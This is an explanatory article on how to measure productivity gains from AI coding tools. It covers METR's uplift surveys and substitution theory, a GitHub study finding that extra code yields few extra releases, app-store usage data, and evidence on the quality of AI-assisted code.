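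METR calls such extras "Cadillac tasks", meaning work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with "making a Cadillac the same cost as a Toyota" while the prices of other cars stay the same. Someone who would have bought the Toyota now drives a Cadillac, but gains less than the difference between the old prices.

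One of the two researchers who wrote *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months and now takes minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be a mistake to call this a massive rise in productivity, since the same person had built almost no software before, which suggests that the apps were worth little relative to the time they would have taken. Stronger evidence is that earlier tools had already reduced that time and the researcher still hadn't built the apps. An app that isn't worth months of work could still be worth weeks, but one that isn't worth building even with last year's tools is probably worth much less.

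### How easily one task replaces another

The size of the gain also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Below 1, the two are complements, and the scarce one limits the result. Cunningham gives a formula for the gain in what a person achieves:

gain factor = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 / (ε − 1))

Here s is the share of time that the faster tasks took before AI, β is the speedup on them and ε is the elasticity. As ε approaches 1, the formula becomes β^s. In METR's square-root case, half the day goes to tasks that become twice as fast, so the gain is 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). The table shows Cunningham's results for a fivefold speedup on tasks that take 10% of a person's time.

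| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (time shares stay constant) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 400% | not possible |

The columns run in opposite directions because tasks can take a large share of time after AI for two reasons. If the tasks are complements and still take 10% of the day when they are five times faster, they must have taken far more of it before, so the person has saved a lot of time. If they are good substitutes for other work, they probably took very little time before, and the person has mostly added new ones. A company can work out the elasticity, and so the gain, if it knows the shares both before and after AI, but not if it looks only at how staff spend their time now.

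Coding and reviewing code are probably closer to complements, since somebody has to check the changes. Chen and Stratton attribute part of the missing gain from agents to slower reviews. METR (2026) uses the same kind of formula to ask how much more research value a researcher creates when they produce eight times as much code.

### When the order breaks down

The proof assumes that people spend their time on whatever is most valuable and know how much AI helps with each task. METR's own 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, since developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

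If these conditions fail, the order can reverse, and the two time measures need not bound the rise in value. In the first example, AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. Suppose a manager believes that AI is best at documents and tells the engineer to spend six hours a day on them. The engineer now produces 6 documents and 4 pull requests, which would have taken 10 hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 10 / 8, or +25%, which is below the +33% on old tasks. Value rises from 4 to √(6 × 4) ≈ 4.90, or +22%, which is less than either.

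METR lists other ways the assumptions can fail. People may spend hours on a new tool because they expect it to help later, so their mix of tasks isn't the best for today. It is also hard to give people an incentive to maximise their productivity. There is no standard way to divide work into tasks, so "Fix the login page" may be one task or five, and the choice affects which tasks count as old.

The person choosing the tasks may also value different things from the person paying for them. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes workers who finish the same work with less effort and take more leisure on the job, or who swap drudgery for tasks they find fulfilling. These workers are better off, though standard productivity measures may not capture the change. Likewise, a developer who enjoys building dashboards may be making a good choice for themselves even when the company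 gets nothing from it.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics or doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers of companies or teams. One question was about speed and three were about value. The value questions included how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

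The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. On one value question, the median was 1.3x for March 2025 in retrospect, 2x for March 2026, and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. If people answer a question about speed by thinking of the tasks they do now, their answers are closer to uplift on new tasks, which the theory predicts will be higher than the increase in value.

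METR had expected a wider gap. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up 4 hours of a 40-hour week and nothing else gets faster, the overall speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if the site gets few visitors.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its earlier trial had overestimated their gains. METR also looked closely at the seven people who put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others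 and had too little information on another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value.

The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a substantial gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value of an employee's work. METR still thinks average gains as large as those people reported are plausible.

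### Estimating how long the work would have taken

Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a compressed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce whatever the user accepted. For the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI gave time savings of 1.5x to 13x for the seven people.

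This estimate covers only the uplift on new tasks that went through Claude Code. METR calls it a soft upper bound on each person's true uplift. The model's time estimates, which METR checked against 34 human ones, were typically off by a factor of two or three and usually too long. Staff who estimated their own speedup also gave lower figures. Time spent on other work lowers the overall figure. Someone who codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings gets an overall figure of (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5x.

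METR also found direct evidence of substitution. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. If the extra work were worth nothing, a 10x time saving for this person would really be about 5.3x, because without AI they would have done only 5.3 of every 10 hours of that work. The extra work is presumably worth something, so the right figure is higher. This is very little data, but in an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude.

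The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that its trials, in which developers did one job at a time, may understate what agents can do for people who run several. But the jobs people give to a third or fourth agent may be the ones that matter least.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three AI models to estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to write each merged pull request by hand, and took the median. It then totaled the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from about 1% in the last quarter of 2025. The share with at least 12 hours rose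 from 7% to 25%. A year earlier, 2% of days had passed 24 hours, but that was only two days out of 101.

The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order but disagreed about how long the work would take without AI. For a typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the trend is more reliable than the level. If an engineer's estimated total for a day exceeds 24 hours, that day must include work the engineer could not have done in it without help. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something else.

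An experimenter can remove substitution by giving everyone the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show the speedup over working without AI. It also didn't measure how often people would choose to do such a job, which is needed to estimate the value of the speedup.

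### From chat logs to the whole economy

Substitution matters more when researchers scale up from single tasks to a whole economy. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic, does this using 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Claude estimated how long the tasks in them would take people with and without its help. By its estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without help and about 80% less time with it. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and weighted the time savings by the wages for each kind of work. They estimated that US labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year over ten years if everyone adopted the AI of 2025 and it never improved.

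METR's simplified calculation assumes Claude helps with 11% of work, weighted by wages. With an elasticity of 1, the total gain is about 0.11 × ln 5, which METR gives as around 17%. This step uses Hulten's theorem, an economic rule that adds up small efficiency gains, weighting each by how much people spent on that activity beforehand. A fivefold speedup is not small, so the result holds only if people keep spending about the same share of their time on each activity.

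METR thinks that 17% is more likely too high, even though it might look like a lower bound because the calculation starts from the old mix of work. O*NET's categories are broad, and people can change their tasks within one. Suppose a translator works ten hours a week on contracts, which AI hardly speeds up. With Claude, the translator spends nine hours on contracts and one on translating colleagues' emails, which would have taken five hours by hand. The translator still spends ten hours on translation, and the work in every chat in Anthropic's logs is done five times faster than by hand. But the translator has gained only the difference in value between an hour of contracts and a batch of emails that nobody had thought worth translating. METR points out that with enough substitution of this kind, any speedup in the logs is compatible with an arbitrarily small rise in value.

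Selection adds to the problem, since people are more likely to ask Claude for help when it will help a lot. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this and say they couldn't see the time people spent checking or fixing the answers after a chat ended. Their 80% time saving amounts to a fivefold speedup, or a 400% productivity gain, which is well above the gains in most experiments. In a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), productivity gains on single tasks were 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments, though much of that evidence comes from older models.

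*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a nationally representative survey of workers, finds that measures built from chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities shared by many occupations. Estimates based on those measures may therefore credit some of the speedup to the wrong jobs. The paper also finds that fewer than half of workers use generative AI in most occupations and tasks, whereas Tamkin and McCrory's scenario assumes universal adoption.

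### Work that nobody could attempt before

Some of the new tasks are valuable, but a measure of speed on old tasks leaves them out. METR's survey report lists this as one way speed can mislead, since AI may make higher-value tasks possible. Anthropic similarly notes that its own estimate covers only faster versions of existing tasks. The largest gains from electricity and computing came when firms reorganised production around them.

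A task that nobody did before can still be worth a lot if it used to be expensive. Suppose the accounting company could check every customer's past invoices for a tax error. By hand the job would take 5,000 hours, or $300,000 at $60 an hour, and finding the errors would be worth $250,000, so the company doesn't do it. Agents then cut the job to 20 hours of an employee's time, or $1,200 plus the cost of tokens. Uplift on old tasks is zero because the company had never done the job, but uplift on this new task is 250x. Most of that uplift reflects real value, because the company gains nearly $249,000 before the cost of tokens.

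A transcript alone doesn't distinguish the value of a personal app that would have taken months to build from that of a tax check that would have cost $300,000. Estimating their value requires knowing whether people would still want the work if it took more time or money than it does with AI, but less than it did before. Cunningham proposes asking people which tasks they would still do without AI, or adding a delay before each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs, and seeing which ones they drop.

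## How much of the extra code becomes software that people use?

The gain from AI can shrink at every stage between writing code and somebody using the program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Developers who adopted agents that worked alongside them changed about eight times as many lines of code as before, but their projects published only 20% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but the total use of new apps did not rise.

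### Matching each developer with another a year earlier

The researchers studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, such as GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Agents such as Claude Code make changes while the developer watches and approves them. Autonomous agents complete a task on a remote computer and submit a pull request. To find out when each developer first used a tool, the researchers combined Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use with the traces that other tools leave in public code. For example, Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the date of adoption was the first time a developer saved a change to such a file.

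Developers often try a new tool during a busy spell, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who never visibly used any of the tools and who had been active on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for some Copilot users). Among the candidates, they chose the one with the closest number of commits over the previous eleven weeks. They went back a year because, by 2025, many developers whose work showed no trace of AI were probably using it privately, and those who did avoid it may have been less active programmers.

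The researchers then divided each developer's weekly counts by that person's average before adoption, and compared each adopter's change with their match's. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily at first. Commits by people who took up agents rose 259% in the first week.

As a check, they ran the same comparison on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on every machine). If the AI results only reflected busy spells, these tools should show similar gains. GitHub Pro's subscribers made 14% more commits, with a margin of error that includes zero, and Docker's adopters made 23% more, against 109% for people who took up agents. Even if all of Docker's 23% were bias, agents would still account for a gain of about 86%. In raw numbers, Docker's adopters made no more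 commits a week than before, while Claude Code's made about four more.

### From lines to releases

The table gives the percentage changes in weeks 21 to 30.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Autonomous agents | Sum of the three | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228 | +741 | +658 | +1,628 | +183 |
| Files changed | +51 | +187 | +52 | +290 | +68 |
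| Commits | +36 | +109 | +34 | +179 | +23 |
| Pull requests | +11 | +65 | +72 | +148 | +22 |
| Projects worked on | +14 | +26 | +14 | +53 | +4 |
| Releases | +10 | +20 | not measured | +30 | +12 |

The paper's best-known figures come from adding the columns. The 180% increase in commits is 36 + 109 + 34, which is slightly off because of rounding, and the 30% increase in releases is 10 + 20. Nobody observed a group of developers going from no AI to all three tools. The autocomplete figure describes people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the other two describe people who took up agents in 2025.

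The commit total also includes an estimate for autonomous agents, while the 30% has no separate estimate for them. Demirer and colleagues left it out because these agents can't publish releases, and because a release belongs to a whole project and can't be divided between the agent's work and the developer's. Without the estimate for autonomous agents, the comparison is 145% more commits against 30% more releases. The 30% probably already includes some of these agents' contribution, because about three-quarters of the developers behind the 20% figure had adopted an autonomous agent, and their projects' releases would contain its code.

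All these figures are averages of individual percentages, so a developer with one commit a week counts as much as one with a hundred. If the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. This matters because AI helped the least active developers most. Among people who adopted agents, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. The tenth who had been changing the most lines changed 3% fewer afterwards, and the tenth with the most releases published about as many as before. A company that depends on a few prolific programmers should expect much smaller gains than the averages in the table.

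The results also differ by tool. Releases rose 29% among people who took up Claude Code. They rose 1% among users of Copilot's agent mode and not at all among users of OpenAI's Codex, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Claude Code's users also had the largest rise in commits, at 199%. The researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tools and how much from the people who choose them, and they suggest that command-line tools may attract more sophisticated programmers.

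### Weak links

One reason for the decline may be that writing code takes only part of the time needed to make software. Economists call this the weak-link argument. Michael Kremer's 1993 version, the O-ring theory, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and left its other parts worth little. Charles Jones has applied the argument to AI. In Jones's formula, as Demirer and colleagues report it, fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending multiplies production by at most 1 / (1 − s). If writing code is 20% of the cost of a program, making it free and instant would raise production by at most 25%.

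Demirer and colleagues apply the idea to the stages of a single production line. Each stage combines the product of the stage before it with effort of its own, which may come from a person, or from an AI whose work a person reviews. Let x be the product of the previous stage, e the effort at this stage and y what this stage produces:

y = [α × x^ρ + (1 − α) × e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here α sets how much weight x carries, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between x and e. When σ is below 1, extra code makes up poorly for missing review. Now suppose that AI multiplies x by a factor A while e stays the same. Dividing the new y by the old one gives the pass-through, which is the factor by which this stage's product grows:

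pass-through = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The new term, θ, is the upstream weight. It is the percentage by which y rises when x rises by 1%, starting from the amounts of x and e the team had before AI.

Take the accounting team, whose pull requests went from 40 to 80 a month, and suppose that its reviewers and testers work the same hours as before. Let θ be one half and σ be 0.25, the researchers' estimate. Then ρ = (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, and with A = 2 the pass-through is

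[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21.

Doubling the number of pull requests increases output at the next stage by about 21%. As A, the factor by which pull requests increase, grows without limit, A^(−3) shrinks to zero and the pass-through approaches 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, a gain of at most 26%. A tenfold increase in pull requests already achieves nearly all of that gain.

The limit depends heavily on σ. With the same θ, it is 26% when σ is 0.25, 100% when σ is 0.5 and 700% when σ is 0.75. At 1 or above there is no limit. The formula also makes the strong assumption that effort is fixed. If the accounting team's programmers use the hours they save to review one another's code, releases will rise by more than 21%. Demirer and colleagues know this, but found no tractable formula in which developers can reassign their time.

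In the model, a gain late in the chain is worth more than an equal gain early on, because it has fewer stages left to pass through. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer therefore suggests that managers move people and money towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, and use AI to cut the red tape around approvals.

### Fitting the model

To estimate σ and θ, the researchers used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps at just one stage, writing lines. They assumed that both values are the same at every stage and looked for the pair that best reproduced the decline. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.25 and θ ≈ 0.75. (The example uses a weight of one half for simplicity, but a higher one fits the data better.) With these values and the measured rise in lines, the formula gives the following percentage gains.

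| Stage | Autocomplete, formula | Autocomplete, measured | Agents alongside, formula | Agents alongside, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54 | 51 | 58 | 187 |
| Commits | 30 | 36 | 32 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 19 | 11 | 20 | 65 |
| Projects worked on | 13 | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 9 | 10 | 9 | 20 |

The formula closely predicts the rise in releases for autocomplete but predicts far too small a rise for agents. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. That conclusion is almost unavoidable under their model. With θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% after five stages, so a 20% rise can't come from extra lines alone. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later work.

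The estimate of 0.25 is weaker than the fit suggests, because the same two values describe Docker nearly as well. Docker's adopters changed 183% more lines, from which the formula predicts 9% more releases, against 12% measured. Docker doesn't write code, so a big rise in lines can occur with a small rise in releases without any AI at the first stage. For instance, people may adopt Docker when they start a new project, which involves a lot of new code long before its first release. Demirer and colleagues answer that tools without AI have much smaller effects at every stage. That is true of Docker compared with agents, but Docker's adopters gained more than autocomplete's in files, pull requests and releases, and the researchers estimated σ from autocomplete. Some people who adopted Docker in 2025 were probably also using AI, which makes the comparison less clear.

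The randomised Copilot experiments by Cui and colleagues don't show the decline either. Pull requests rose more than commits in those experiments, whereas in the GitHub comparison autocomplete raised commits by 36% and pull requests by 11%. The experiments' margins of error are wide enough that commits may have risen more. The weak-link account is still plausible, and it fits the slower reviews that Chen and Stratton found in firms, but 0.25 is best read as an illustration of how strong the effect could be.

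### What the counts leave out

The fall from 741% to 20% overstates the loss if some of the new lines are padding. Demirer and colleagues count lines removed as well as lines added, so a routine that an agent writes on Monday and rewrites on Tuesday counts at least twice. They accept that wordy code may inflate the counts of lines and files, but not of commits, pull requests or releases. Starting from pull requests, the gain falls only from 65% to 20%. Even this comparison assumes that a pull request still holds as much work as it used to. The researchers point out that the average commit didn't contain fewer lines after adoption. But if agents use more lines for the same job, a commit can hold less work without getting any shorter.

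Releases are also an imperfect measure. For each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks and counted how many published a release that week. If the accounting company ships on the first Monday of every month, it publishes twelve releases a year whether each contains 40 pull requests or 80, so the count misses the extra work. The count can also overstate the gain. Projects per developer rose 26%, and a developer who contributes to more projects will have more releases counted even if no project ships more often.

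The researchers also had to drop everyone whose projects had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, because they divide by each person's earlier average, which would be zero. That left only about 12% of the agent users counted in the commit figures. This excludes people who used an agent to ship their first program, who may be among those whom agents help most.

It is also unclear how much of the 20% gain in releases agents caused. For commits, the researchers subtract Docker's gain from the agents' gain to get a cautious estimate. The same subtraction for releases leaves about 8 percentage points (20 − 12), with a margin of error that includes zero. But Docker may help people publish software, in which case the subtraction underestimates the effect of agents. The data are consistent with agents increasing releases by anywhere from almost nothing to 20%.

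The study covers only public projects, and most commercial software is private. Using internal GitHub data for November 2025, the researchers found that their method identified 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent. The rest used it only in private projects. Among the people identified, 73% of agent use was public. The researchers find this reassuring, but it is less so for the other three-quarters, many of whom presumably work for companies. A company may have stricter reviews than a public project, which would slow the extra code down, or it may have customers already waiting for the features.

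The main estimates also use no data from after the start of February 2026, so only developers who had adopted a tool by early September 2025 reached week 21. The effects were still growing at that point. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The gain from autocomplete stayed flat in 2022, when its model didn't change. The researchers conclude that better models caused most of the growth. If so, newer agents have probably increased the amount of code further, and perhaps the number of releases too.

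Two of the three researchers, Demirer and Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft, according to the disclosures made with their paper. Microsoft also supplied some of the data. The results aren't very favorable to the company, since Copilot's agent mode shows smaller gains than Claude Code at every stage and almost none in releases.

### More apps, but no more use

To see whether people used the new software, Demirer and colleagues collected records up to May 2026 from four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come installed on new devices.

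The number of new releases rose on three of the four platforms. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google Play's monthly additions fell from more than 120,000 in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions increased from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, but the growth began in 2024, before agents were common. SourceForge showed no change, perhaps because its developers use less AI.

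The researchers then totaled the use of each month's new apps over their first three months. They counted installs on Google's two stores and ratings on Apple's, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. Between 2024 and 2025, total use of new apps was roughly stable on Apple's store and Google Play. It fell quickly for Chrome extensions, continuing an earlier decline. If AI had produced a few very popular apps, or thousands of small ones with a few hundred users each, the totals should have risen.

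The share of apps that almost nobody uses has also grown. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. On Google Play, the share with fewer than 100 downloads rose by a smaller amount.

Users can gain even if total use stays flat. Someone who switches from a general budgeting app to one designed for freelancers has a better tool but spends no more time on budgeting. Demirer and colleagues say in one place that the growing share of unused apps rules out this kind of gain, and in another only that the evidence doesn't strongly support it. The weaker claim is the right one. The share of Apple's new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the monthly number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least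 ten ratings rose by a third. More apps with small audiences and no increase in total use is roughly what we would expect if people were finding apps that suited them better.

The marketplace figures also cover only new apps. Most professional developers work on existing programs, and the figures exclude improvements to those. If a shopkeeper's accounting software gets faster, the shopkeeper benefits, but the number of new apps stays the same.

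### Weak apps or slow discovery

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat use and can't tell which is right. The first is that the extra apps aren't very good. AI may let people publish an app quickly without helping them to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. When publishing takes little effort, people also publish ideas that they would once have dropped, much as they take on other low-value tasks that AI makes quick. Code that works badly would also keep use flat.

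The other explanation is that users don't find the apps. People discover software through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and none of these expands when developers publish more. If twice as many apps compete for the same attention, the average app gets half as much, even if it is as good as earlier apps.

The two explanations have different implications for AI's long-run value. If discovery is the problem, good apps should gain users after their first three months, and better search could speed this up. If the apps are weak, their use will stay low until the products improve. Tracking the same apps for longer would help to distinguish between these explanations, but agents had been widely available for barely a year when the data ended. Ratings and installs are also rough measures of benefit, since a person may install an app and never open it again.

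The researchers don't explore a third possibility, that some of the extra code goes into programs people build for their own use. Many people now do this, as one *Formal Uplift* researcher did with Claude Code. If such a program appears in an app store, it looks like a failure even if its one user is happy with it, and most are never listed there.

### Later counts

The number of new apps kept rising after the study's data ended. According to TechSpot (2026), the analytics firm Sensor Tower counted almost 560,000 new apps on Apple's store from January to June 2026, against about 600,000 in all of 2025. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, gives the same firm's count for the first quarter as 235,800, which leaves about 324,000 for the second. Tilley also reports that the yearly number of new apps fell 48% between 2016 and 2024. Tilley's percentages imply close to 900,000 new apps in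 2016, so the 2025 total was only a partial recovery. At the first-half pace, about 1.1 million new apps would be released in 2026.

App releases also rose in data from Appfigures, another analytics firm. TechEDT's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) reports that first-quarter releases were up 60% from a year earlier across Apple's and Google's stores, and 80% on Apple's alone.

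AI may not be the only cause of the increase in app releases. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) lists AI coding tools first, but also points to developers who learned to market apps through TikTok and Instagram, where some unknown apps quickly won millions of downloads. Those successes would encourage more people to publish apps even if writing them had become no easier. Demirer and colleagues also can't separate apps that exist because AI made them easier to build from apps that exist because people want AI products.

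App downloads rose just 2% in the first half of 2026 while new releases doubled, according to Mendes (2026) in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, explains that the download figure comes from Sensor Tower via *The New York Times*. It agrees with the flat use in the earlier data, but it is a less precise test of whether people use the new apps because it also covers established ones. People who already have banking, map and messaging apps have little reason to download more, however many new apps there are.

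Activity on GitHub has grown even faster. Demirer and colleagues found that the monthly numbers of merged pull requests and new public projects grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then began to climb faster in early 2025, especially pull requests. By September 2026, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), developers were publishing 16.46 million commits a month that credited an AI tool, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, and 87% of them credited Claude Code. Part of that rise may come from developers switching to tools that sign their work, since the count includes only commits that name the AI. The paper warns that this activity doesn't establish how much more usable software resulted.

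## Does more AI-assisted code mean better or worse software?

It can mean either, because the value of a team's code depends on how many changes the team makes and how much the average change is worth. AI increases the number of changes, but the evidence on their average value is mixed. Companies that use AI heavily don't seem to undo a larger share of their changes, and in one experiment developers who took over AI-assisted code had no more trouble extending it than those who took over code written without AI. But open-source projects that adopted Cursor ended up with more complicated code, and human reviewers would have rejected about half of the test-passing fixes written by 2024 and 2025 models.

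### When a count can stand in for value

The total is the product of two numbers:

total value = number of changes × average value per change

Suppose the accounting team merged 100 changes a quarter before it had agents, with an average value of 1 per change. With agents it merges 200, and the average falls to 0.6. The number of changes doubles, but total value rises only 20%, from 100 to 120, so the 100 added changes contribute an average of 0.2 each. If the average had fallen below 0.5, total value would have dropped. In general, if the number of changes grows by a factor of k, total value grows only if the average stays above 1/k of its old value.

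The arithmetic doesn't show which changes lost value. The team may still make its 100 good changes and have added 100 trivial ones that it would never have made by hand, or all 200 may be somewhat worse because reviewers have half as long for each. The team could drop trivial changes and lose little, but it would need more reviewers if the problem were rushed reviews.

Somebody also has to read and test each change, and adapt it whenever the code around it changes. If this upkeep takes work worth 0.3 per change over the change's lifetime, the team's net gain was 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70 before agents and is 200 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 60 with them. Net gain has fallen 14% even though total value has risen 20%.

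A manager can therefore use the count as a proxy for value only if the average stays about the same when AI arrives.

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measures, such as blood pressure, used in a drug trial in place of the outcome patients care about. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out three conditions for a valid surrogate. It must respond to the treatment, predict the outcome, and capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last condition means that once doctors know a patient's reading on the surrogate, learning whether the patient took the drug would not change their prediction.

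Surrogates can fail this last condition badly. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. But in a large trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

For the accounting team, the treatment is AI and the surrogate is the count of changes. The 200 changes would have been worth 200 if made by hand, but are worth 120 when made with agents. The count fails Prentice's condition because predicting value from it also requires knowing whether the team used AI. It would fail even if value were proportional to the count among teams that work by hand and, separately, among teams that use agents.

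None of the studies below measures the average value of a change directly. The researchers looked instead for signs that changes were going wrong.

### Reverts and bug reports

The largest dataset in which quality seems to hold up comes from Jellyfish's customers. *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* (Arcolano, 2025) used pull requests that about 200,000 developers at roughly 1,000 companies had merged since June 2024. Arcolano, who was Jellyfish's head of research, defined a company's adoption rate as the share of coding time in which its developers used AI. Companies merged about twice as many pull requests per engineer at full adoption as at none.

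Arcolano found no statistically significant relationship between AI use and either the number of bug tickets teams opened or the share of pull requests they later reverted (undid). Teams that used more AI resolved more bugs. Arcolano thinks this is because they gave AI bugs from their backlogs, which tend to be well described and easy to check.

Pull requests at full adoption added about 18% more lines but touched the same number of files. This is some evidence that AI isn't inflating the number of pull requests by splitting work into smaller pieces. The extra lines could be more thorough work or just wordier code.

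The doubling does not measure what AI caused. Each point in Arcolano's data is one company in one week, and the median company's adoption rate rose from about 22% to nearly 90% over the period, so the trend mixes changes within companies with lasting differences between them. The trend also varies with how widely a company spreads its code across repositories (separate stores of code). Pull requests rose fourfold between no adoption and full adoption at companies that keep their code in few repositories, but did not rise at those that spread it most widely. A job that crosses several repositories may need a pull request in each, so the count partly reflects how a company divides its code.

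Reverts catch only changes that break something quickly and obviously. Teams don't revert a feature that no customer opens, or a routine that works but takes the next programmer a day to understand, and they often repair a faulty change with another one instead of undoing it. Bug tickets depend on somebody using the software and complaining. The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays steady. If a team reverts 1% of its changes and goes from 400 changes a year to 800, its customers face eight bad changes instead of four.

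Selection could also hide harm. Companies with thorough tests and strict reviewers may be more willing to let their staff use AI, and may still have low error rates even if AI adds errors. Arcolano's findings concern tools that developers direct themselves. Fully autonomous agents produced less than 0.2% of the merged pull requests, so we can learn little about them from the data.

### Handing the code to somebody else

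An experiment can deal with some of these problems. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change, which reverts would not reveal. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of these solutions without AI.

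In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with an assistant. The new participants then took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether the solution they received was written with or without AI. The researchers concluded that any advantage from AI was at most small and highly uncertain, and they saw no consistent sign of harm. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a metric that marks code down for more than 25 known bad patterns. The paper's first author works for CodeScene, the company behind the metric.

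This is good evidence about the AI-assisted code that developers wrote in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions in a chat window. Borg and colleagues point out that their experiment predates coding agents. They randomly assigned only who inherited the code. They treat the first phase, when the code was written, as observational, so the people who wrote with AI may have differed from those who wrote without it.

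Each successor also took over only one feature. A programmer can usually follow one slightly bloated feature, but may struggle with a program that has accumulated two hundred of them over a year. Borg and colleagues name code bloat as a risk for future study, along with "cognitive debt", which builds up as developers leave more of the thinking to their AI assistants.

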